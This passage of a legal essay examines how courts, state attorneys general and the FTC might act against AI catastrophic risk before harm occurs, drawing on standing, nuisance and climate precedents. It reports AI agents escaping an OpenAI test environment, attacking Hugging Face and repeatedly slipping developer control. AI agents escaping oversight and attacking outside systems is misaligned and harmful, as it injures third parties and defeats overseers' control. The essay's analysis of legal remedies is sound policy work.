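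Later rulings have weakened the ozone decision. In 2007 the same court said that a plaintiff needs both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm once that increase is counted. In 2009 the Supreme Court, in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, refused to infer from the size of an environmental group's membership that some member would suffer harm. Mank (2010) read this as a rejection of standing based on probability and argued that a "realistic threat" of harm would be a better test. He expected the decision to matter most in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, because it had been more generous to plaintiffs than the court in Washington, D.C., in cases about the procedures government agencies must follow.

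*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the Supreme Court decision most favourable to the nurse. It let Massachusetts challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and the majority wrote that "the risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real". But Massachusetts had two advantages that the nurse lacks. Rising seas had already taken some of its coast, and the Court gave it special consideration because it was a state.

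### Risks that everybody shares

The developer would also object that the nurse has no more at stake than anybody else. Federal courts do not hear general complaints about how the country is run, because voters can take those to their representatives. But in *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court distinguished such complaints from concrete injuries that many people share, such as those caused by a mass accident. That distinction seems right, since otherwise a company could avoid being sued by endangering everyone instead of a few people.

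The objection is stronger against sweeping remedies. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), 21 young people asked a court to order the federal government to plan an end to fossil fuel emissions. The Ninth Circuit accepted that climate change was already injuring some of them but held that no court could design and supervise such a plan. A judge could much more easily supervise a check on one company's test network.

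State courts, which apply their own rules on standing, may be more open to these suits. In *Held v. Montana* (2024), 16 young people successfully challenged a state law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases when reviewing projects. Montana's Supreme Court rejected the argument that, because climate change affects everybody, the plaintiffs had no standing. It relied on the state constitution's right to a clean and healthful environment, which California's constitution lacks.

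California's courts are flexible about standing in general, but some of the state's most useful laws add their own requirements. Since 2004, a private person has been able to sue under California's unfair competition law only after losing money or property. A private person suing over a public nuisance must show an injury different in kind from everybody else's, but the state does not have to. A developer could move a case that raised a federal question to federal court, but if it proved that the plaintiff lacked federal standing, the judge would normally have to send the case back to state court.

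Federal law may also restrict what state courts can decide. In *Suncor v. Boulder County*, oil companies argue that federal law prevents Colorado communities from suing them under state law over climate damage. Donovan (2026) reports in *Big Oil on Trial* that the Supreme Court heard the case on 5 October 2026 and had not ruled by mid-October. Only eight justices are taking part, and a tie would leave in place a Colorado ruling that lets the claims proceed. A broad victory for the companies would encourage AI developers to argue that state courts should not decide claims about a worldwide technology, although the oil companies rely partly on the Clean Air Act, which does not cover AI.

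### The suit to stop the Large Hadron Collider

The closest precedent for the nurse's case is about particle physics. In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring of magnets on the border between France and Switzerland. The collider smashes subatomic particles together so that physicists can study the fragments. Sancho and Wagner alleged that it could destroy the Earth in any of three ways:

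- by setting off a reaction that turned the planet into a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter
- by creating a tiny black hole that swallowed it
- by producing a particle called a magnetic monopole, which would start another runaway reaction

They admitted that scientists had competing theories about what the collisions would do. CERN, the European organisation that built the collider, had asked its own safety group to look into these fears, and the group found no basis for concern. Its main argument was that cosmic rays have caused similar or more violent collisions on the Earth and other astronomical bodies for billions of years, and those bodies still exist.

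Sancho and Wagner had trouble finding a law that the experiment might break. They sued the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and CERN under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions. The US District Court for the District of Hawaii's decision in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) depended on whether the collider was a major federal action. The United States had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about 9%, and earlier courts had found 10% of a project too little to qualify. The United States also had no vote on CERN's council. CERN took no part in the case, and the Swiss embassy wrote to dispute how the plaintiffs had delivered their complaint.

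Chief Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the suit on 26 September without deciding whether the collider was safe or whether the plaintiffs had standing. She acknowledged that the debate concerned not only physicists, but wrote that the purpose of the environmental statute was not to bring that debate into federal court, and that disagreements over policy belonged in the political process.

The government had also argued that the injury was not personal. According to Tan, who wrote about the case for a technology law journal, the government said the collider would have to destroy the entire world to affect Sancho. On appeal, the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) filed a brief for a group of physicists, including two Nobel laureates. The brief likewise called the claim speculative and not particular to the plaintiffs.

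The Ninth Circuit ended the appeal in August 2010 with *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), a short decision that does not bind later courts. The judges held that Wagner lacked standing because he had shown no "credible threat of harm", only that the experiments might have bad consequences. They added that the US government had not caused the danger and could not remove it, because CERN controlled the collider. They did not adopt the argument that a danger to the whole world is too widely shared to support standing.

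By the time of the appeal ruling, 29 months after the complaint, physicists had been colliding particles for nine months. If Wagner had been right, the courts would have acted too late.

Most of the reasons Wagner lost would not help an AI developer in California. The developer runs its own tests, a local court can order it to stop, and a state-law claim does not depend on how much federal money is involved. The nurse's main problem would be showing a credible threat, but the nurse has better evidence than Wagner had. AI agents have already escaped from a test and attacked an outside company, whereas no accelerator had ever made even a small black hole. AI also has no equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence that the accelerator was safe. But the nurse would still need forecasts to show that a break-in could lead to mass death. Experts disagree about those forecasts, and a cautious judge could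 call them speculative.

### Negligence without an injury

Even with standing, the nurse needs a legal claim. The obvious one is negligence, which requires carelessness that has caused actual damage. A driver who carelessly runs a red light and hits nobody may get a fine but owes no compensation. The damage requirement also protects some plaintiffs. If exposure to a danger counted as damage, the time limit for suing would start at once, and people who waited to see whether they became ill might lose their claims.

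Courts have tested this rule mostly in cases about poisonous substances. Michael Buckley was a pipefitter for New York's Metro-North railway, and his work covered him in asbestos dust for about an hour a day. His experts said this had raised his risk of dying from cancer by between 1 and 5 percentage points. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), decided under a federal law for railway workers, the Supreme Court held that while he had no symptoms, he could not recover damages for his fear of cancer or a lump sum for future medical check-ups. The Court worried that tens of millions of people might have similar claims. If an added risk of up to 1 in 20 was not enough, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that the nurse might well survive would not be either.

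Some state courts have compromised by awarding exposed people the cost of medical check-ups, which a court can work out even if it cannot put a price on the risk. In *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987), chemicals from a New Jersey town's landfill had contaminated the well water of 339 residents. The state's Supreme Court refused to compensate them for an added risk of disease that nobody had quantified, but it upheld an award of about $8.2 million for annual check-ups.

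Courts in California and Delaware disagree about whether people can claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fall ill. California's Supreme Court allowed such claims in *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), where waste from a tyre factory had polluted four people's wells. Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Baker v. Croda* (2023) that an increased risk of illness is not an injury without some present physical harm.

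Monitoring is of little use to the nurse in either state. A doctor can look for an early tumour, but no examination will reveal whether AI agents will attack a hospital next year. Monitoring would be more useful to a business whose network the agents have already entered. The business could ask the developer to pay for several years of searches for hidden access, much as the New Jersey residents could claim the cost of years of check-ups.

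English law is stricter. In 2007 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected claims by workers with pleural plaques, which are patches of scar tissue on the lining of the lungs that almost never cause symptoms or turn into disease. The plaques showed that the workers had inhaled asbestos and might later develop something worse, but the judges held that the plaques, the risk and the workers' anxiety were not damage, separately or in combination. Insurers had been paying such claims for about 20 years. Scotland's parliament reversed the result there in 2009 with a statute that treats the plaques as an injury. Legislators can therefore relax the damage requirement, though this statute still depends on a physical change in the body.

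The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, does not relax the requirement to show harm. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property that people use only for work and any data that they use for work. Companies cannot claim, so the directive would not have helped Hugging Face. Agents that a developer tests internally are probably not on the market, which would put them outside the directive.

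In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) treats the directive and a proposed AI Liability Directive, which the EU never adopted, as signs that lawmakers recognise how hard it is for people harmed by AI to prove their claims. Making proof easier helps only people whom AI has already harmed.

### How likely must a disaster be?

Courts have long been willing to stop some dangerous activities before anybody is hurt, especially when neighbours complain. The best-known modern example is *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services, Inc* (1981). SCA ran a toxic waste landfill, most of it inside the village. It had buried cyanide, arsenic, mercury and other poisons in steel drums and paper bags above an abandoned coal mine. After a 104-day trial, a judge ordered the company to close the site, dig up the waste and restore the land, and the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld the order.

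SCA argued that a court may not stop an activity unless there is a "dangerous probability" of harm. The judges agreed but held that the village had met this standard, because the chemicals were "highly probable" to escape into the air, water or soil. They pointed to cracks in the ground about half a mile away, where the old mine was collapsing, and to tests showing that liquids could pass through the soil more easily than SCA had expected.

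The harm did not have to be close in time for the court to call the threat imminent. One engineer testified that the ground above a mine sinks, on average, 40 years after the mine closes, and this mine had closed only 23 years before the trial began. But SCA meant to leave the waste there permanently, and the ground nearby was already moving. A plaintiff suing over an AI risk could similarly argue that a danger is imminent once a developer has created the conditions for it, even if nobody can predict the year of the disaster.

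Other parts of the decision would also help such a plaintiff. A biochemist had testified that the chemicals might explode, although he could not write down the exact reaction or say when it would happen. SCA's experts denied that the chemicals could explode, but the court found his opinion at least as plausible as theirs. The court also did not defer to the state's environmental agency, which had issued permits for the site, because the agency had relied on inaccurate data from SCA. By the same reasoning, an official approval should not protect an AI developer if the regulator based it on the developer's faulty safety tests.

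However, the village had an advantage that the nurse lacks, because the landfill was already a nuisance and only the worst of the damage was still to come. Drums had arrived leaking, trucks had spilled chemicals on the main street, and residents had complained of headaches and nausea.

Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought that "highly probable" was too strict a test for the most serious dangers. In a separate opinion, he proposed that courts require a lower probability the more severe the possible harm. Otherwise, he warned, someone engaged in a potentially catastrophic activity could continue until he had "driven an entire community to the brink of disaster". He accepted that a slight possibility might still be too little for an injunction. No other judge joined this opinion, so it is not binding even in Illinois.

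The choice between the two tests could decide a case about catastrophic risk. The landfill and AI figures below are invented. The AI figures come from the earlier example of a risky training method, and the cost of stopping is the extra profit the developer would lose. The last column assumes that a judge stops the activity if the expected damage exceeds the cost of stopping it, which is a more mechanical rule than Ryan's.

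| Activity | Yearly chance of disaster | Damage | Expected damage per year | Yearly cost of stopping | Majority's test | Weighing severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landfill | 60% | $50 million | $30 million | $10 million | Stop | Stop |
| AI training, higher estimate | 1 in 1,000 | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $300 million | Continue | Stop |
| AI training, lower estimate | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $100 million | $300 million | Continue | Continue |

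The majority's test would close the landfill but allow the AI training, even when the training's expected damage is more than 30 times the landfill's. Weighing severity corrects this, but the result then depends on a probability nobody knows. The break-even probability is 3 in 10,000, and it changes with the other assumptions. If the method is also worth $600 million a year to the developer's customers, stopping it costs $900 million and the break-even probability rises to 9 in 10,000.

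If the nurse asked only for the outside check, a judge could order it without deciding which expert is right about the odds. The check takes a month and halves the risk for a year. It would cost the developer $30 million, made up of $5 million in fees and $25 million in delayed profit. It would prevent $500 million of expected damage if the odds are 1 in 1,000 and $50 million if they are 1 in 10,000, which is more than it costs in either case.

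Multiplying probability by severity would be a poor test on its own for the very largest harms. If a life is worth $10 million, a figure close to those US agencies use, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-billion chance of that has an expected cost of $80 million, so almost anyone with a frightening enough theory could stop an expensive project. That is a good reason to keep the Ninth Circuit's requirement of a credible threat and to weigh probability against severity only after a plaintiff has met it. Under that rule, Wagner would still lose, but a plaintiff suing over an AI risk might succeed with records of a near miss.

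At present, though, the nurse would have to rely on rules closer to those of the *Wilsonville* majority. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.*, a 2008 case about the effect of naval sonar on marine mammals, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who wants an order before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. The Court removed two restrictions that a lower court had placed on the Navy's training exercises. California's own courts are more flexible before trial and let a strong legal case make up for a weaker showing of harm, or the reverse.

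The nurse would also have difficulty showing a danger different from the one the general public faces. The Illinois State Bar Association summarises a case in which 13 owners and occupiers of farmland sued over a planned sand mine. An appeals court let part of their claim proceed because they had described specific dangers, including the use of explosives. All of them had land within half a mile of the mining company's property, so the danger to them differed from the danger to the general public. Living near an AI company's offices doesn't put a person in more danger than living far away, which makes it hard for any private person to bring a nuisance claim over AI. The village of Wilsonville sued on its residents' behalf, and in California a city attorney can do the same.

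### The Dutch climate cases

Dutch law largely avoids the problem of personal injury by letting foundations and associations sue on behalf of the people whose interests they represent. Urgenda, an environmental foundation, used this rule to sue the Dutch state. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the country cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020.

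The court based the state's duty on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. These rights require a government to act against a "real and immediate" risk, and the judges held that a risk can be immediate even if the harm is decades away, provided it directly threatens the people concerned. They also rejected the defence that the Netherlands contributes very little to global emissions, because every country could make the same argument. The 25% figure came from scientific and international agreement on the minimum developed countries had to do.

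Dutch courts are still willing to give the government such orders. Dagblad010's *Hof* (2026) reports that Greenpeace won a ruling early in the year that requires the state to set binding targets for the whole economy within 18 months. On 24 November an appeal court suspended the order for aviation and shipping but left the rest in force while the state appeals.

Orders against companies have been harder to keep in place. In 2021, a court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% from 2019 levels, including emissions from the fuel its customers burn. This was the cut that ClientEarth wanted Shell's directors to make. The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in 2024, but Shell did not win on every point. Houthoff's *The Hague Court of Appeal denies all claims in climate case* (2024) explains that human rights can affect what private parties owe one another, so a company may have to limit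 its emissions even if no statute requires it to. Cornerstone Barristers' *Shell escapes duty to reduce emissions (for now)* adds that groups such as Milieudefensie, the environmental organisation that brought the case, could enforce this duty directly. The claim failed because the judges found no scientific agreement on a percentage for an individual company like Shell.

Both sides argued the case before the Dutch Supreme Court on 22 May 2026. According to Milieudefensie (2026), its lawyer Roger Cox objected that the appeal judges had used a broad standard to decide that Shell had a duty and a much narrower one to decide what the duty required. After a last exchange of written arguments, an independent adviser to the court gives an opinion. In the Chambers guide *Climate Change Regulation 2026*, Roessingh, Hinse and van der Rijt (2026) expected the opinion by early 2027 and the judgment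 between April and September.

Milieudefensie changed its approach in a second case, brought in May 2026, which asks a court in Amsterdam to stop Shell producing oil and gas from fields that it decided to develop after 1 January 2022. The court could ban particular projects without deciding the percentage by which Shell must cut its emissions, and the appeal judges in the first case had said that investment in new fields might break Dutch law. Shell has moved its headquarters to London since the first case began, but Milieudefensie argues that Dutch courts can hear the new one because the damage occurs throughout the Netherlands. Roessingh and colleagues warn that if the court agrees, anybody could bring climate claims in the Netherlands against companies from around the world.

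Other European courts may not follow. In May 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected climate claims against BMW and Mercedes-Benz. The Chambers guide calls the decisions the first final judgments by a top European civil court on whether companies have a civil-law duty to cut emissions.

If the nurse lived in Rotterdam, a Dutch foundation could bring the case, and the court would not ask how the nurse's risk differed from everyone else's. It would have to decide whether it could hear a claim against a developer in San Francisco, and then what that developer's duty of care required. An order to reduce catastrophic risk by 45% would fail for the same reason as the order against Shell, since there is no agreed way to measure the risk. The court would be more likely to ban the developer from testing hacking agents on a network with a path to the internet, because a judge would only need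 to decide that no careful company would run the test that way.

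## What can attorneys general and the FTC do before harm occurs?

In the Netherlands, a foundation could sue on the nurse's behalf. The nearest equivalent in California is the state attorney general, who can sue a developer even if nobody has lost money yet.

An attorney general can sue without showing a loss because the state is enforcing its own law. A prosecutor can charge a drunk driver who hit nobody, and civil enforcement works in much the same way. Some statutes expressly cover future conduct. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a judge stop anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, and Florida's equivalent applies to a person who is "likely to violate" it.

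### Who can use California's Unfair Competition Law

Private people could also once sue under California's Unfair Competition Law without having been harmed, because the law let anyone sue on behalf of the public. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a Californian activist who claimed no personal harm, used it to sue Nike over allegedly false statements about conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. The California Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2002 by four votes to three, treating Nike's statements about its own operations as commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection than political speech. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million.

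Other plaintiffs abused this freedom. Some lawyers sued small businesses in bulk over minor violations, then offered to drop the cases for a few thousand dollars each. Voters responded in 2004 by approving Proposition 64, which required private plaintiffs to have lost money or property but left the attorney general's powers intact. Only public prosecutors can collect civil penalties under the law. Since 2024, the attorney general has also been able to seek a defendant's profits, while private plaintiffs can do so only if the money was originally theirs.

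Nonprofits may still be able to sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation loses money or property when it diverts staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as that work is separate from the lawsuit. The US Supreme Court took a stricter view of such spending a year later, but its ruling binds only federal courts.

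Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought by a group of nonprofits, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants and asks only for court orders. Its examples include an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs will probably need the *Aetna* decision to show a loss of their own, which the attorney general does not have to do.

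### California's complaint against OpenAI

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC it controls in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. The state argues that the Hugging Face break-in was foreseeable. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI knew that its models could behave destructively and deceptively, removed safeguards for testing, and used a testing environment with known weaknesses. Meanwhile, it had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) adds that the state accuses OpenAI of not setting up the continuous monitoring its own safety policy called for.

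The state criticises OpenAI for noticing the attack so late. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. OpenAI's technical report says its own staff detected suspicious activity on 19 July. That was still six days after the attack ended, so the discrepancy matters little to the state's argument about monitoring.

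California alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without details. It could include dozens of minor cases in which an agent reached a website it should not have, or several nearly as serious as the July attack. California blames OpenAI for the lack of detail. The state served a subpoena on 30 September and says it received little more than blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

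The state also relies on harm that has not happened. It fears that rogue agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals, emergency services and banks, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (Barmann, 2026). The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

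California wants an injunction against the unfair practices, an order to end the public nuisance, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to restore money that people and organisations lost. That would help Hugging Face, for example, only if the judge treated its clean-up costs as money to be restored rather than as damages, which are not available under this law.

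OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent report, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. In the statement Smalley quotes, it also complained that the state was singling it out for a problem that all large AI developers have found.

The objection that the state has singled out OpenAI is weak as a legal defence. A company that alleges selective enforcement generally has to prove that the state chose it for an improper reason, and showing that competitors did the same thing is not enough. The objection is stronger as a criticism of policy. If a court slows down only OpenAI, customers may move to competitors whose tests are no safer. And since the figure of 80 came from OpenAI itself, other developers may decide to tell regulators less. The state could reduce both problems by sending the same questions to every large developer and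 lowering penalties for those that disclose promptly.

### What the state has to prove

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A judge decides the case without a jury, even when the state asks for penalties.

To show that a practice is unlawful, the state must prove that the practice broke another law. California's main computer crime statute punishes people who *knowingly* access a system without permission. No human at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so to use this statute, the state would have to attribute the agents' knowledge to the company or show that staff knew what the agents were doing. A public nuisance is also unlawful, so California can use the same facts for both of its theories.

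Unfairness is more flexible and less predictable. California's appeal courts have not agreed on a test for consumer cases. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, while others ask whether it goes against a policy already in a statute, a regulation or the constitution. The weighing test suits a dangerous experiment quite well, because the state can compare the cost of properly isolating the test network with the damage an escape could do. But a judge using it would face the same argument over probabilities as the nurse would.

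The fraud claim avoids that argument. California would have to show only that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards were likely to deceive the public, not that any customer believed them or lost money. OpenAI can answer that the statements were accurate when it made them, or that general assurances about safety are too vague to be false. But an assurance of constant oversight is fairly specific, and the state can point out that staff let the agents continue after the 27 June alert.

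To establish a public nuisance, California has to prove that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in causing a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health, safety or the use of property. The state can point to the attacks that have already taken place, but those mostly injured particular organisations, and breaking into one company's servers looks more like a private wrong. Or it can argue that the tests endanger everyone who relies on a computer, which better describes a public harm but depends on a forecast.

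California has some precedent for treating a hazard as a nuisance before it has hurt everyone it threatens. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeal court held three companies responsible for lead paint inside old houses, because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The companies had to pay into a fund for inspecting houses and making them safe, including houses where no child had yet fallen ill. After the appeal court limited the fund to homes built before 1951, the companies settled for $305 million.

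A fund like this may be the closest American law comes to making a company pay for a risk. Its size depends on the cost of removing the hazard, so a judge does not have to put a price on harm that may never happen. An AI developer might have to pay for hospitals to search their networks for hidden agents, or for the kind of cyber defences that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to support. But while lead paint remains a hazard until somebody removes it, an AI developer can switch off a test, and there may then be nothing left to clean up.

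Other courts have refused to stretch nuisance law that far. In 2019 a judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay Oklahoma $465 million over its marketing of opioid painkillers. The Oklahoma Supreme Court reversed the judgment in 2021, mainly because selling a lawful product seldom violates a right the public holds in common, a manufacturer does not control its product after the sale, and a company could remain liable for its products forever if nuisance law applied to them. The court thought legislators should decide how to deal with the opioid crisis. A California trial judge also rejected a nuisance claim against opioid makers in 2021, though mainly for lack of evidence linking their marketing to improper prescriptions.

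Oklahoma's second reason hardly applies to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had not sold the agents to anyone. They were running on its own research systems, and it could have stopped the test at any time. That makes the case more like one about a badly run landfill than one about a drug. Oklahoma's reasoning would be a greater obstacle in a suit about what customers do with ChatGPT. The argument for leaving the matter to legislators is harder to dismiss, because a comprehensive AI bill is before Congress and Barmann notes that OpenAI supports it, though the bill protects nobody until it passes.

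An injunction is meant to prevent future violations, so California must persuade the judge that the danger continues, whichever legal theory it uses. OpenAI will point to its new safeguards. The state can reply that other incidents came to light after July, and that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September but, according to Headwaters Wire, resumed on 1 October. OpenAI will have to explain what changed in those six days, though the short pause is not evidence that the repairs were poor.

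California would have an advantage over the nurse in seeking an order before trial. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a dispute over a hazardous waste site, the California Supreme Court set a rule for public bodies enforcing a law that provides for injunctions. Once the public body shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant shows that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, it overcomes the presumption and the judge weighs both sides. For a company of OpenAI's size, an indefinite ban on training would probably count as grave harm, but a month's delay for an outside check probably would not.

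### What counts as a violation?

The statute sets a maximum of $2,500 per violation but does not define a violation. Judges decide case by case what counts as one, so the possible totals against OpenAI vary enormously. In the table, the number of agents and the attackers' 17,600 actions come from the complaint as Headwaters Wire reports it, and the number of people in the last row is invented.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both defendants |
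|---|---|---|---|
| A day of the attack | 3 | $7,500 | $15,000 |
| A loss of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| An agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| An action by an attacking agent | 17,600 | $44 million | $88 million |
| A Californian who saw a misleading statement | 5 million | $12.5 billion | $25 billion |

The Foundation will probably argue that it did not run the tests, which would halve most of these figures if the argument succeeded. OpenAI could also argue that its violation, if any, was deciding to run an insecure test, and that it made that decision once or a few times, however many actions the agents then took.

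California judges have counted violations in very different ways. In a case about misleading price comparisons by Overstock, an online retailer, the judge counted days and set a penalty of $6.8 million. In another, about Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the judge counted individual communications, such as brochures and the instructions packed with each device, at $1,250 apiece. In 2022 an appeal court upheld about $302 million of that penalty but struck out the part for sales conversations, because there was too little evidence of what the salespeople had said.

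If courts follow the Johnson & Johnson case, a developer could face far larger penalties for a misleading sentence about safety than for an unsafe test. Prosecutors would then have a reason to present a case about danger as one about deception, and developers would have a reason to promise less. The totals in the last row are unlikely, because the judge must consider how serious and deliberate the conduct was and how much the defendant can afford, and the constitution forbids excessive fines.

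The amounts in the middle rows are too small to deter much. In the earlier example, the risky training method added $300 million a year to the developer's profit, so even paying $88 million would leave the developer well ahead. Making it surrender the $300 million would remove the incentive, but the state would need to trace that money to the violation. Tracing it is difficult for an internal test, which earns nothing directly and may contribute a little to many later products. For a wealthy developer, the injunction is therefore probably the most important thing California has asked for.

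### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on its users. The ten counts include negligence, misrepresentation and public nuisance, and the state wants up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). The Florida Attorney General claims authority to bring the case in the public interest and wants Altman held personally liable. The suit was moved to federal court, but a judge returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

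On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. *Florida AG asks court to prevent OpenAI from advancing its frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the request's main demand as a ban on developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Florida also wants OpenAI to keep minors off ChatGPT, stop collecting children's data, and stop describing the product as safe, accurate or reliable. OpenAI responded that it was cooperating with officials and had already paused its most capable training runs. On the day of the request, it cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

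The court does not appear to have ruled on the request. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) still counted Florida's case as pending in mid-October. OpenAI has since released other models.

The request does not make clear what an independent guardrail is or who would approve one. It is also unclear what counts as a new model, since developers adjust existing models all the time. OpenAI might need permission even to make ChatGPT refuse more requests about weapons. A judge might also question whether a complaint about a product's effects on Floridians justifies banning research in San Francisco. OpenAI can argue that one state should not regulate work done in another, while Florida can answer that an escaped agent could attack a Florida hospital from anywhere.

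A narrower request, such as the outside check the nurse wanted, would have a better chance because OpenAI would know what to do and the judge could tell whether it had complied. But such an order would leave most model development unrestricted, which is presumably why it would not satisfy Uthmeier.

Politics may explain some of the difference. Florida was due to elect an attorney general five weeks after the request, and *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) takes its title from Uthmeier's slogan-like demands. An elected official gains more from asking a court to halt a famous company's work than from negotiating the design of a test network. Elections also make enforcement uneven, because a danger that voters have not heard of may get no attention. But the cases come from both parties. Uthmeier is a Republican and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is a Democrat, and it is hard to think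 of another technology on which both would want a court to intervene so early.

### The Federal Trade Commission's power over likely harm

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act across the whole country. Its statute prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it meets three conditions:

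- It "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers".
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

A careless test of hacking agents fits the second condition well, since hospital patients cannot protect themselves from an AI company they have never dealt with. The third condition requires weighing costs against benefits, as in the nurse's case, where the outside check cost $30 million and prevented at least $50 million of expected damage. The first condition is the hardest to apply because it is unclear whether an enormous injury counts as "likely" when the chance of it is small.

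In a 2016 decision against LabMD, a medical laboratory in Atlanta, the FTC's commissioners reasoned that a practice can be unfair when the possible injury is large, even if its likelihood is low. A LabMD employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a document containing the personal details of about 9,300 patients. Nobody could show that a thief had used the document. An administrative judge dismissed the case in 2015 because injury was possible but not probable, and the commissioners overruled that decision. Their reasoning is close to the sliding scale that Justice Ryan proposed for the Illinois landfill, and it would allow the FTC to act on a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe.

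LabMD appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama. When the court suspended the FTC's order during the appeal, it doubted that "likely" could include something with a low likelihood. The court's reading of the word is the more natural one. Its final decision in 2018 did not decide that question. Instead, the judges threw out the order because its requirement that LabMD run a reasonably designed security programme was too vague to enforce. They held that the company could not tell what would satisfy the order, and that a later judge would end up managing its security piece by piece. Mr Justice Trower made almost the same objection to the order ClientEarth wanted against Shell.

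The FTC has since written more specific orders, which name particular safeguards and require outside assessments. Such an order could cover an AI developer's test network. It would be much harder to write one about whether a model has the right goals, because nobody yet knows which precautions would be enough.

The FTC also has limited power to collect money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned a $1.27 billion award against a group of payday lenders. It held that the provision the FTC had relied on for decades allows injunctions but not the recovery of consumers' money or a defendant's profits. The agency can still seek compensation in other, slower ways. It generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, but it can obtain an order and then seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks it. Facebook's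 $5 billion fine, for example, was for breaking an earlier agreement.

*AMG* left the FTC's preventive power largely intact. The agency can still ask a federal court to stop a company that is violating the law or "is about to violate" it. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia held in 2019 that those words do not cover misconduct that has ended, so the FTC, like California, would have to show that an unsafe practice was continuing or about to resume.

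In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that it wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could be costly and force changes to the design of its models. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law, but its demands may reveal whether near misses like OpenAI's are common, which a shareholder or private plaintiff would struggle to find out.

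President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, so the agency's choice of targets may follow the White House's priorities more closely than before. A change of president could also lead the agency to drop an inquiry or open one.

### The Meta settlement

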